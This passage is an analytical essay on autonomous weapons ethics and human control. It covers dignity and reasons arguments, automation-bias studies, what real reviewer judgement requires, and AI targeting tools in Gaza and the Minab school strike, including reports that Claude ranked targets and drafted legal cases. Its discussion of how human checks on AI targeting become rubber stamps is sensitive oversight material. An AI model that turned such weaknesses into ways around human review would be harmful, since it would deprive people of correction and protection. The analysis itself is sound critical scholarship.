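Sparrow examined one such objection in *Robots and respect* (2016), using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even enemies in war must treat each other as persons. By checking whether someone is a fighter, a soldier acknowledges that the person may have a right not to be attacked. If a robot does the checking, it can seem that no one decides whether the target lives or dies.

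But Sparrow also saw a serious difficulty, which is that we could regard the robot as a tool. The relationship that matters would then be between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates does not know who is there either, and a mine kills anyone who sets it off. A response to Sparrow, also titled *Robots and respect*, argues that the contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher likewise doubted that an attack by a machine violates its victim's dignity any more than the same attack by a human.

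These comparisons are weaker than they look. The missile officer may not know anyone's name, but somebody has studied the building, concluded that it is a barracks and inferred that the people inside are soldiers. When the person hunter kills a man, nobody has ever believed that that particular man was a fighter. The software gave him a score, but the commander believed only that there were fighters somewhere in the town and never knew he existed.

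Anti-personnel mines share this feature, but most states have banned them under the Ottawa Treaty of 1997, which does not cover mines designed to destroy vehicles. The treaty shows that the law can distinguish between people and vehicles as targets. It doesn't prove that governments accept the dignity argument, because they adopted it mainly because mines maim so many civilians, often years after a war.

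Artillery is a harder comparison, because a gunner who shells a wood where enemy soldiers are probably hiding does not consider them one by one. Somebody has at least judged that the people in that wood at that hour are likely to be soldiers. But that judgement can be very rough, and then the gunner differs little from a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to hunt people in an area full of fighters.

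Understood this way, the dignity argument separates the three weapons quite well. The interceptor's targets have no dignity to violate. An officer using the tank hunter can judge in advance that the people inside an enemy tank on a battlefield are fighters, and will nearly always be right (the main exception is a crew trying to surrender). Nobody can judge this in advance about the people in a town, because whether each is a lawful target depends on what that person is doing at the time.

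The argument is also weaker against a drone that hunts a particular enemy general by recognising his face, because people chose him and considered whether to kill him. Its supporters may not like this consequence, but the argument regains its full force if the drone mistakes someone else for him.

### Custom and religion

Sparrow based his case on custom rather than on the missing judgement. He argued that custom partly determines what counts as disrespect. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt, and custom helps determine which treatment of a corpse does so. If people widely regard sending a robot to kill someone as contemptuous, armies have a reason not to do it. Sparrow conceded that this makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than critics might like, but he thought it strong enough to justify a treaty.

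Customs change, though, and Simpson and Müller expect people's horror at armed robots to fade as robots become ordinary. They point out that shoppers were at first reluctant to use self-checkout tills but got used to them, and that nobody now thinks artillery more disrespectful than fighting face to face.

The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues found that fully autonomous lethal force is unpopular, which supports Sparrow, ten years after he appealed to public revulsion. But people who saw AI as beneficial were considerably more supportive of military AI in general, as we would expect if familiarity reduces resistance. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show a trend, and it measured support, not respect. In any case, better performance would not answer an objection that rests on custom, but a change in public opinion would, so such an objection is a poor basis for a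 permanent red line.

A religious version of the dignity argument would still apply if people grew used to robots, because Catholic teaching holds that a person's dignity comes from God. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. Several secular theories of human rights offer people who don't share the Catholic belief another reason for the same conclusion.

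The pope also warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. This agrees with Sparrow's view that putting the machine on trial would be pointless. However, the principle of human oversight covers all uses of force, including the interceptor. It doesn't settle whether a person must approve each attack or only supervise the weapon, so a captain who can switch off the ship's gun might satisfy it.

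### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object that the machine has no moral reason for what it does. Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which rejects their view, divides it into two claims. The first is that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a set of rules, and the second is that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

The claim about rules was a good criticism of Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", a part of the weapon's software that would make it comply with ethical requirements. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow objected that a machine can tell murder from other killing only if it can apply ideas such as intention, legitimacy and justice, and that no list of rules captures why murder is a great evil. But today's AI systems learn mostly from examples rather than from hand-written rules. They might imitate good moral judgement closely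 without anyone having written it down, so this claim no longer tells us much about how well machines will perform. The claim about reasons would stand even if the imitation were perfect:

1. Killing someone in war is permissible only if the killer acts for the right reasons, such as protecting people from attack.
2. A machine does not act for reasons at all, because it does not understand what it is doing.
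3. So it is never permissible for a machine to kill.

The usual reply is to imagine a soldier who joined the army because he enjoys killing. He sees an enemy gunner about to fire on a field hospital and shoots him, with pleasure. The soldier may be a terrible person, but he was permitted to shoot, and it would be absurd to tell him to let the patients die because his motives were wrong. The facts about the gunner and the hospital made the shooting permissible, and those facts would be the same if a machine had fired.

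Someone who accepts this reply can still say that motives matter to some degree. If a commander could send either this man or a decent soldier who shoots equally well, the decent soldier may be the better choice, but only because their performance is equal. If the decent soldier killed more civilians by mistake, the commander would have a strong reason to send the other one. Robillard says that Purves and his co-authors argue only that autonomous weapons are *pro tanto* impermissible, meaning that the lack of right reasons counts against using them but other considerations can outweigh it. Lower civilian casualties might well outweigh this objection.

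The argument also treats the weapon as enough of an agent for its lack of reasons to be a moral defect, but not enough of one to have reasons. If the weapon is only a tool, the reasons that matter are those of the commander who launched it, and these may be good.

The test cases confirm that the argument is flawed. A homing torpedo and an anti-tank mine understand their victims no better than the weapon that hunts individual people does. The argument therefore applies equally to all three, and it excludes the interceptor only because the interceptor kills nobody. It gives no special reason to protect people from machines that target them individually.

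Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous weapons systems and the moral equality of combatants* (2020) that soldiers on both sides of a war are parties to a kind of contract. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of the life they take. A commander cannot pass this permission to attack on to a robot, so sending a robot breaks the contract and disrespects the enemy soldiers it attacks.

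This explains why soldiers as well as civilians might have a complaint against autonomous weapons. But no soldier has signed such a contract, so we have to infer its terms from what soldiers accept in practice, and they have faced mines and homing torpedoes for generations. One could reply that mines and torpedoes are mere tools, while an autonomous weapon takes over a human decision, but then the contract argument depends on the dignity argument to explain why that matters. The contract argument also gives a tank crew the same complaint as a soldier on foot, so it supports a much wider ban than one on targeting people.

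### Systematic killing

Arkin counted a machine's lack of fear and anger in its favour. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), count it as a danger. Some of the worst episodes in history involved killing that was organised, methodical and unemotional, and they think autonomous weapons would recreate the conditions for it:

1. A system that sorts people into targets and kills them as a matter of routine leads those who run it to value the targets less and to feel less like the authors of what they do.
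2. People in that state of mind are less likely to hold back, or to refuse an order.
3. So autonomous weapons will weaken restraint in war, even if they rarely hit the wrong person.

Greater accuracy does not answer this objection, and may make the problem worse. People who run an unreliable weapon have to keep watching it and thinking about whom it might kill, but they can easily stop thinking about a weapon that almost never makes a mistake. The objection still depends on a prediction about how the people who use the weapons will change, and that prediction could be false.

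The evidence that autonomous weapons would make systematic killing more likely is mostly historical. But people planned and carried out past systematic killings without these weapons, so that history doesn't show that the weapons would increase the risk. Arkin's army survey also found a link between anger and mistreatment, which suggests that human emotion is an unreliable protection. A fair test would compare how often people who run autonomous weapons, drone pilots and infantry question a target or call off an attack, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

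As a warning, however, the argument fits the right weapon, the person hunter. The interceptor does not sort people at all. The tank hunter sorts vehicles, and although its operators may gradually forget that there are crews inside, the number of tanks limits the killing. The person hunter turns a whole population into a list of possible targets. Software that produces long lists of people for officers to approve does the same, so the argument is about targeting people on a large scale, whether or not a human approves each target.

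### Drawing the line at people

The dignity argument and the systematic-killing argument both support treating the person hunter more strictly than the tank hunter. A rule based on them would have to deal with targets that fall in between, such as the pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns that Islamic State drove in Syria and Iraq. Simpson and Müller thought autonomous weapons could soon recognise armoured vehicles and artillery by their shape and heat, and could also be used against these trucks.

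A weapon that attacks pick-ups nominally targets vehicles, but it is much closer to one that hunts people than an anti-tank weapon is. A better test than whether the target is a vehicle or a person is whether an officer can know in advance that anyone in or on it is a fighter. Tanks pass this test, and pick-ups with heavy guns pass in some places, though a militia may use one to carry its wounded. Motorcycles fail because civilians ride them too.

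It is less clear that the rule should have no exceptions. In the earlier example, soldiers wrongly killed 10 civilians per 1,000 attacks, an autonomous weapon killed 6, and the same weapon with a human check killed fewer still. Where the check is possible, dignity and the casualty figures both favour it. They conflict only where the check is impossible, for example because of jamming, and the army would send soldiers rather than call off the attack. An absolute rule would then lead to four more civilian deaths per 1,000 attacks. The dignity argument alone does not show that the rule is always worth those deaths, especially since we let gunners shell a wood on a rough judgement about who is in it. The better argument for an absolute rule is practical. An exception for places where the enemy jams radio links would cover much of the front in a war like the one in Ukraine, and an army that wanted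 to use the exception could build its drones without a radio.

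## What human judgement must consist of

The human check in that example saved lives because the person caught some of the weapon's mistakes. If that person had approved every attack, the check would have saved nobody, but the army could still have truthfully reported that a human authorised each one. A human-judgement requirement is a rule that a person must exercise real judgement over a given decision, whatever the machine advises. Anyone who writes such a rule has to define real judgement, because the usual phrase "a human in the loop" doesn't.

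### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system detects something, chooses a response and carries it out. A person is *in* the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves, and *on* the loop if it acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are *out* of the loop if nobody can approve or stop the system's actions once it is running. For example, a ship's captain might press a button to let a gun fire at each incoming missile, watch the gun fire by itself with a hand on the off switch, or launch it on an unmanned boat that has no radio.

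These terms describe a person's position but not what the person knows or thinks about. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) repeats an example of someone whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. That person's action is required, but it involves no decision. A supervisor on the loop may be just as powerless, as Heyns warned, if there is too little time or information to object. An officer who spends a day studying an empty stretch of sea before switching on an interceptor has probably exercised more judgement than one who approves forty strikes an hour.

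Suppose that targeting software recommends 100 vehicles for attack and that 10 of them are not lawful targets. Reviewers look at all 100, reject 2 of those 10 and approve the other 98, which the army then attacks. The review has lowered the error rate from 10% to about 8%, and a person has approved each of the 8 mistaken attacks.

| Reviewers | Wrong recommendations caught | Wrong attacks | Reviewers' decisions that were right |
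|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 of 10 | 10 of 100 | 90% |
| As in the example | 2 of 10 | 8 of 98 | 92% |
| Careful | 8 of 10 | 2 of 92 | 98% |

The table assumes that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, though real reviewers sometimes would. If an army graded its reviewers by how often they were right, someone who approved every recommendation without reading it would score 90%. The army should instead grade them by the share of wrong recommendations they catch.

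### How people treat a machine's advice

The 2 in 10 figure is invented, and nobody seems to have published a real one for officers checking targets in a war. The closest experiments measure how readily people change their answer after hearing from an adviser.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's. They practised five times, then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. After most answers, an adviser made a recommendation and the participant could change the answer. The experimenters presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, and they randomised whether the advice was right.

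Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 19% for people least familiar with AI, 29% for those in the middle, and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overrate their understanding of it. If so, a short introductory course might make reviewers worse. But the experimenters did not assign familiarity at random, so some other difference between the groups could explain the pattern.

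Changing an answer is also not always automation bias, since a person who swaps a wrong answer for a right one has used the adviser well. The participants had little skill of their own to rely on. On average they got only 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5. The experiment therefore shows how people defer when they are unsure, but it doesn't directly measure how often a competent reviewer lets an error through.

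*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the comparison group (14% against 23% of the time in the paper's summary tables, and 6.5% against 11.6% in its comparison of average switching rates). They also took more notice of the adviser's record. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, while the comparison group's rate was almost the same in both cases.

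Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, and they suggest that military education helped, though they say they cannot prove it. Part of the gap may be because the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right when practising, against 52% for the comparison group, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice tended to change their answers less. Skill alone doesn't obviously explain why the cadets distinguished between tested and untested advisers, so the finding is still encouraging. But the cadets were students who spent about twelve minutes on a survey for a small amount of course credit, and an officer in the sixth hour of a shift, with a commander waiting, may behave differently.

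Better software may make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers improve the targeting software until only 2 of its 100 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewers, who now trust it, catch neither. The army is better off, because 2 wrong attacks go ahead instead of 8, but it no longer has a working check. If the enemy then finds a way to fool the software and 30 recommendations in 100 are wrong, all 30 may pass.

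A good reviewer has to know when to believe the machine, which is harder than always trusting or always distrusting it. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Telling reviewers to distrust the machine would not solve the problem, because people also reject correct information. When the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correct information about the aircraft and the crew rejected it, as Kahn and colleagues point out. Researchers call this error algorithm aversion.

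### Three standards

Governments and campaigners have proposed three phrases to describe the human role in using an autonomous weapon. The best known is "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the campaign group Article 36 with moving it to the centre of the debate, as a proposed legal requirement for control over individual attacks. Human Rights Watch defended a strict reading of the phrase at CCW talks in May 2025, according to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025). On this reading, people must exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it, because only then can they judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

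The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Someone can exercise judgement well before an attack, such as when planning the mission, and "appropriate" sets no minimum.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has combined judgement and control in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Britain told the group in May 2025 that judgement is the ability to decide where, when and how to use the weapon, and that control is the means of intervening and of managing the weapon's effects. Either can fail without the other, as when a weapon malfunctions after a commander has judged well, or when a pilot with perfect control of a drone judges badly.

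The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, sets out what human judgement should involve. States should have a human assess the legal obligations, and should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, restrict it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", and make sure that it can be deactivated in time or can disable itself. These are recommendations, and states still differ over their legal weight. Before the group adopted its final report, Türkiye said that the wording on judgement and control creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

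Three hypothetical weapons show where the standards differ. A "no" in the last column means the weapon would go against the measures recommended in the draft.

| Weapon | Meaningful human control, read strictly | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Context-appropriate human judgement and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts tanks in one valley for an hour. The commander can switch it off but does not see each target. | No | Yes | Yes |
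| Hunts tanks across a province for a week. Nobody can recall or disable it. | No | Possibly | No |
| Hunts people. An officer watches each attack on video and has time to stop it. | Yes | Yes | No, if "military objects" excludes people |

The American phrase allows the most. It could permit the week-long hunt if the armed forces decided that careful planning was enough judgement, although the ordinary law of war might still forbid it. The CCW phrase permits the hour in the valley, which strict meaningful human control would forbid. Strict meaningful human control, taken alone, still permits a supervised weapon that hunts people, because it concerns who decides, not what the target is.

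None of the three phrases addresses the reviewers who let 8 errors through. The CCW draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, so it excludes software whose recommendations an officer approves. The officer's approval also appears to satisfy the demand for control over each attack.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account of control that engineers could design for and that did not depend on somebody pressing a button. They began with a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza about when people are responsible for their everyday actions. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that produced it can respond to strong reasons against it and is the person's own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to go outside to help someone and still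 be unable to, so his behaviour doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are other people's, so the process is not the person's own.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its operators and the rules they follow as parts of the process by which people act. They derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control from this view.

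The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, in a way that people can demonstrate and verify. To spell this out, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Imagine watching a Wimbledon final, leaving to make coffee, and coming back to see Federer win. It has in fact started to rain, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's match too, so your belief is true, but you don't know it, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. A weapon that tracks the presence of children near a target must likewise get the answer right in situations other than the actual one:

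- If children were there, the system would register them.
- If no children were there, it would not register any.
- If what it registered gave people a reason to call off the attack, the attack would stop.

A system can give correct answers and still fail this test. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

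The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, pilots should check before a flight that the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do, and designers should make that check possible.

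Suppose a drone hunting for missile launchers destroys the vehicle under netting near the town, and the vehicle is in fact a launcher. In the drone's training images, however, every launcher was under netting and no drilling rig was, so the software learned to recognise netting. The drone would also have destroyed a drilling rig under the same netting, so the attack fails the tracking condition even though it hit a lawful target. It would also fail if a bus had stopped beside the launcher and the drone had still attacked.

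Now suppose an engineer knows about the netting but believes decisions about use are the commander's business. The commander knows she will have to answer for the strike, but believes the software recognises launchers. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for what it does, so the attack also fails the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind of split between programmers and commanders as a responsibility gap.

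Having an officer approve each attack does not help if she relies on the software's label, because she would also have approved the attack on the rig. If she has a thermal image that shows the difference, and time to look at it, she and the drone together may track what matters. The army could also confine the drone to places where no civilian drives a large vehicle, just as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists could use a separate lane.

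### What control leaves unsolved

Engineers can use the two conditions to decide what to test, but not how good the results must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that someone has to set a reliability threshold, and that people who disagree about which reasons are relevant will also disagree about whether a system tracks them. They also accept that control does not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can meet both conditions and still be guilty.

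Tracing also needs only one suitable person, who could be an engineer who finished work years before the attack. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* defends looking beyond the operator. It describes a strike that kills six noncombatants and argues that the public should also ask about the control exercised by the developers and by the planner who authorised the weapon for that area. Looking beyond the operator is sensible for preventing accidents and assigning responsibility, but it does not satisfy the dignity argument, which requires somebody to have considered whether the particular person attacked was a fighter.

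Linda Eggert thinks that governments and scholars expect too much of control in general. Eggert (2024), in *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'*, a chapter in a book on military AI, examines the three problems that it is supposed to solve:

- *Compliance.* Control might ensure that weapons obey international humanitarian law, but that law permits some killing that is morally wrong, such as harming civilians as a side effect of fighting for an unjust cause.
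- *Dignity.* People can understand the value of a life, but they are also capable of extreme cruelty, so a human decision is no guarantee of respect.
- *Responsibility.* Punishment requires a culpable person, but compensation does not. States can owe reparations for wrongs whose perpetrators are dead.

The point about compensation is sound but limited. Another chapter of the same book records that in 1996 the United States agreed to pay Iran nearly 132 million dollars over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. But relatives do not learn from a payment who was responsible, which Sparrow thought they were entitled to know. Eggert himself suggests that control matters because it turns a machine's wrongful harm into a human failure to prevent it. An officer who could and should have stopped the drone is responsible for not doing so.

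That works only if the officer has a real chance to step in, and she argues that the speed of autonomous weapons, which is part of why armies want them, also stops people from controlling them. If meaningful control means direct control in real time, as she believes, then a weapon under such control isn't autonomous, and demanding control amounts to demanding a ban. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reject her definition, since on their account a person can control an outcome from far away and well in advance. Her argument doesn't refute theirs, but it is a serious problem for a government that promises both machine speed and a human decision on every attack.

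### Knowledge, time and the power to refuse

Together, the experiments and the philosophy suggest that to judge a machine's recommendation, a person needs knowledge, time, independent information, the authority to refuse, and the prospect of answering for the decision afterwards. A fast system that produces many recommendations can take away all five, even if nobody intends it to.

Knowledge includes the law, the local situation and the ways the system tends to fail. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, listed what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law where it would be used, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Much of this knowledge goes out of date.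 If engineers update the software every fortnight, what an officer learned about its weaknesses in March may be wrong by April.

In an eight-hour shift, a reviewer has 20 minutes for each recommendation if there are 24, one minute if there are 480, and 20 seconds if there are 1,440. Twenty seconds may be plenty for deciding whether a fast object on a radar screen is a missile, but it is not enough to find out whether a man carrying something long is a fighter or a gardener. The Interagency Institute, a research group, warned the CCW meeting in May 2025 that control is meaningful only while the pace of operations stays within human cognitive limits.

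Reviewers need independent information as well as time, because looking longer at the picture that misled the software achieves little. Independent information means a different sensor, a report from someone nearby, or at least the raw data without the machine's label. Romeo and Conti, in a 2025 study that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the best designs against automation bias get people to examine the output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Getting a second source usually requires another flight or a phone call, so hurried headquarters staff will be tempted to skip it.

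Reviewers have authority to refuse only if they can say no without having to prove the machine wrong or damaging their careers. They also need to be able to decline an attack that is lawful but wrong. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they would follow the rules of war better than people do, which also implies that good judgement takes more than compliance. This authority weakens as the number of recommendations grows. A reviewer who rejects one in ten has two or three refusals to explain after a shift of 24 recommendations, but 48 after a shift of 480. If approving takes one click and refusing means filling in a form, most people will start approving.

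Answerability means that someone will later ask why the reviewer approved a target, and the reviewer will be able to answer. After 480 decisions nobody remembers number 212, and the log may show only a name and a time. In the example, it would show 8 wrongful attacks that named officers had approved. If those officers had 20 seconds for each decision, it would be unfair to put most of the blame on them, and the commander who set the pace should answer for it.

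When a missile is a few seconds from a ship, nobody has time to judge the individual case, so the only human judgement is the earlier one about the target profile. When there is more time, an army can test whether its reviewers are really judging. It can mix recommendations it knows are wrong in with the real ones, block any attack based on them, and count how many of the wrong ones the reviewers reject. If they reject 2 in 10, the commander can cut the number of recommendations per shift or add a second source of information, and then repeat the test.

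## AI that recommends targets to people

The CCW draft would not require an army to run that test on its targeting software, because it excludes systems whose recommendations a person approves. The draft's limits on area, duration and type of target apply to a recognition program in a drone that attacks on its own, but not to the same program on an analyst's computer. Human Rights Watch (2024) has long campaigned for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but it accepts that Israel's targeting tools in Gaza are not autonomous weapons, since a person decides separately whether to attack.

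International humanitarian law still binds an officer who relies on a decision-support system. But it does not specify how long a review must last, how recent the intelligence must be or how many targets one person may approve in a day. If reviewers have only seconds and see only the software's output, the software largely determines whom the army attacks.

### How a person or a building becomes a target

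Armies organise targeting differently, but the work usually has seven steps:

1. Data: the army collects satellite images, intercepted calls, phone locations and informants' reports.
2. Scoring or detection: software gives a person a score or picks out an object in an image.
3. Nomination: an analyst proposes the person or object as a target, or the software does so once a score passes a threshold.
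4. Human review: somebody checks that the target is what the file says it is.
5. Legal check: a lawyer or commander considers whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.
6. Strike: a commander approves the attack and a crew carries it out, with a last chance to notice that something has changed.
7. Assessment: somebody finds out who died and whether the army was right about the target.

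If people all work from the same file, they can miss an early error at every later step. When a database lists a school as a naval headquarters, a careful lawyer will assess whether attacking a naval headquarters is lawful, and will probably approve. Extra approvals help only if somebody looks at evidence the others have not used.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has two well-known tools of this kind. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender suggests people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that "the machine" produced 100 in one day during the fighting of May 2021, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). These were proposed targets, not air strikes. In the war that began with the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army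 said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) points out that this was more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014. The army's figure does not show how many of the targets came from software.

Human Rights Watch reconstructed how Lavender probably works from a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division, and a book by the unit's commander. Analysts give the software a list of people they already suspect of belonging to an armed group. The software finds what those people's surveillance data have in common and looks for the same features in everyone else's. Sharing a chat group with a suspect could raise someone's score, and so could repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which people also do when fleeing bombs. In *Civilian harm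 is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock says that everyone in Gaza gets a score from 1 to 100 and becomes a target if it is above a threshold.

This technique is called positive-unlabelled learning. Its training data include suspected members but no confirmed civilians. The people without a label could be either, so it is hard to measure how often the software flags a civilian.

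The best-known account of how officers used Lavender is the journalist Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), based on anonymous interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home, and the army often bombed him there. Two of the officers said that the rules at that time allowed the army to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior fighter.

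At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list wrongly included 3,700 people. Checking that the target was a man would catch the error if a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother.

Nobody has independently audited the 10% figure, and the error rate near the threshold can be higher than the average. Suppose that 1,000 people score above 90 and 50 of them are not fighters. The army then lowers the threshold to 80 to get more targets, which adds another 1,000 people, 300 of whom are not fighters. The overall error rate is now 17.5%, but the rate among the added people is 30%.

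The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects most of this. In April 2024 it said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence (full statement in The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database*, 2024). In a longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. It says an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

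The army's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, which described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had used in Gaza since 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The rest of the denial mostly concerns the army's rules, while the officers described what people did. Both accounts could be true if analysts treated a 20-second look as the independent examination the rules require.

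In the 2026 documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, 24 Israeli military personnel describe the bombing to Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor. The army now acknowledges that commanders worked with numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted as 'Collateral Damage'* (2026). The army says the thresholds determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to weigh each case. One soldier in the film says that 20 civilians became the benchmark for strikes on junior fighters. Both sides now agree that there were thresholds, but they disagree about whether officers treated them as permission.

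Other claims in the film are weaker. One participant says commanders approved a strike that could have killed 500 civilians. The IDF told Ynetnews that it had never planned or approved anything close to that (*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*). *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, in The Times of Israel, found no supporting information for the claim in the film. The IDF also argues that intelligence staff see only the early stages of planning. The film-makers reply that some of their sources took part in final authorisations.

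Veterans told the newspaper *Haaretz* in October 2026 about poor targeting that did not depend on AI. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* reports that, according to one of them, reservists who had never worked in intelligence searched for minor targets and marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and can suggest targets, rank them and recommend weapons. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

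Accounts differ on how much of the targeting work a language model did. Military Times, in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), reported that Anthropic's model Claude ranked targets within Maven and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, described a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. If the model both ranks a target and drafts the legal case for striking it, the lawyer reviewing that draft needs another source of information to check it independently.

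The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab was one of the first day's targets. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. A 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and play markings, and the school had a website.

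Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described several causes to the Los Angeles Times. The main intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The order for an overwhelming first blow left little time to check targets. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information.

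The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection teams by about 90%, reducing the staff at Central Command from ten people to one. These teams help draw up lists of places the military must not strike, including schools, according to Michigan Public (2026). No one from the teams reviewed the Minab site.

Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed people rather than AI. Human analysts had compiled the target list over decades and had missed the school or failed to record it. These sources spoke in March, long before the investigators described over-reliance on Maven, and the investigators knew more about the case. But both explanations can be true. The school was on the list because of old intelligence, the analyst's warning never reached the people who could have removed it, and nobody caught the error in time because of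 haste and misplaced trust. No public evidence shows that software mistook a school for a naval base or decided to attack it.

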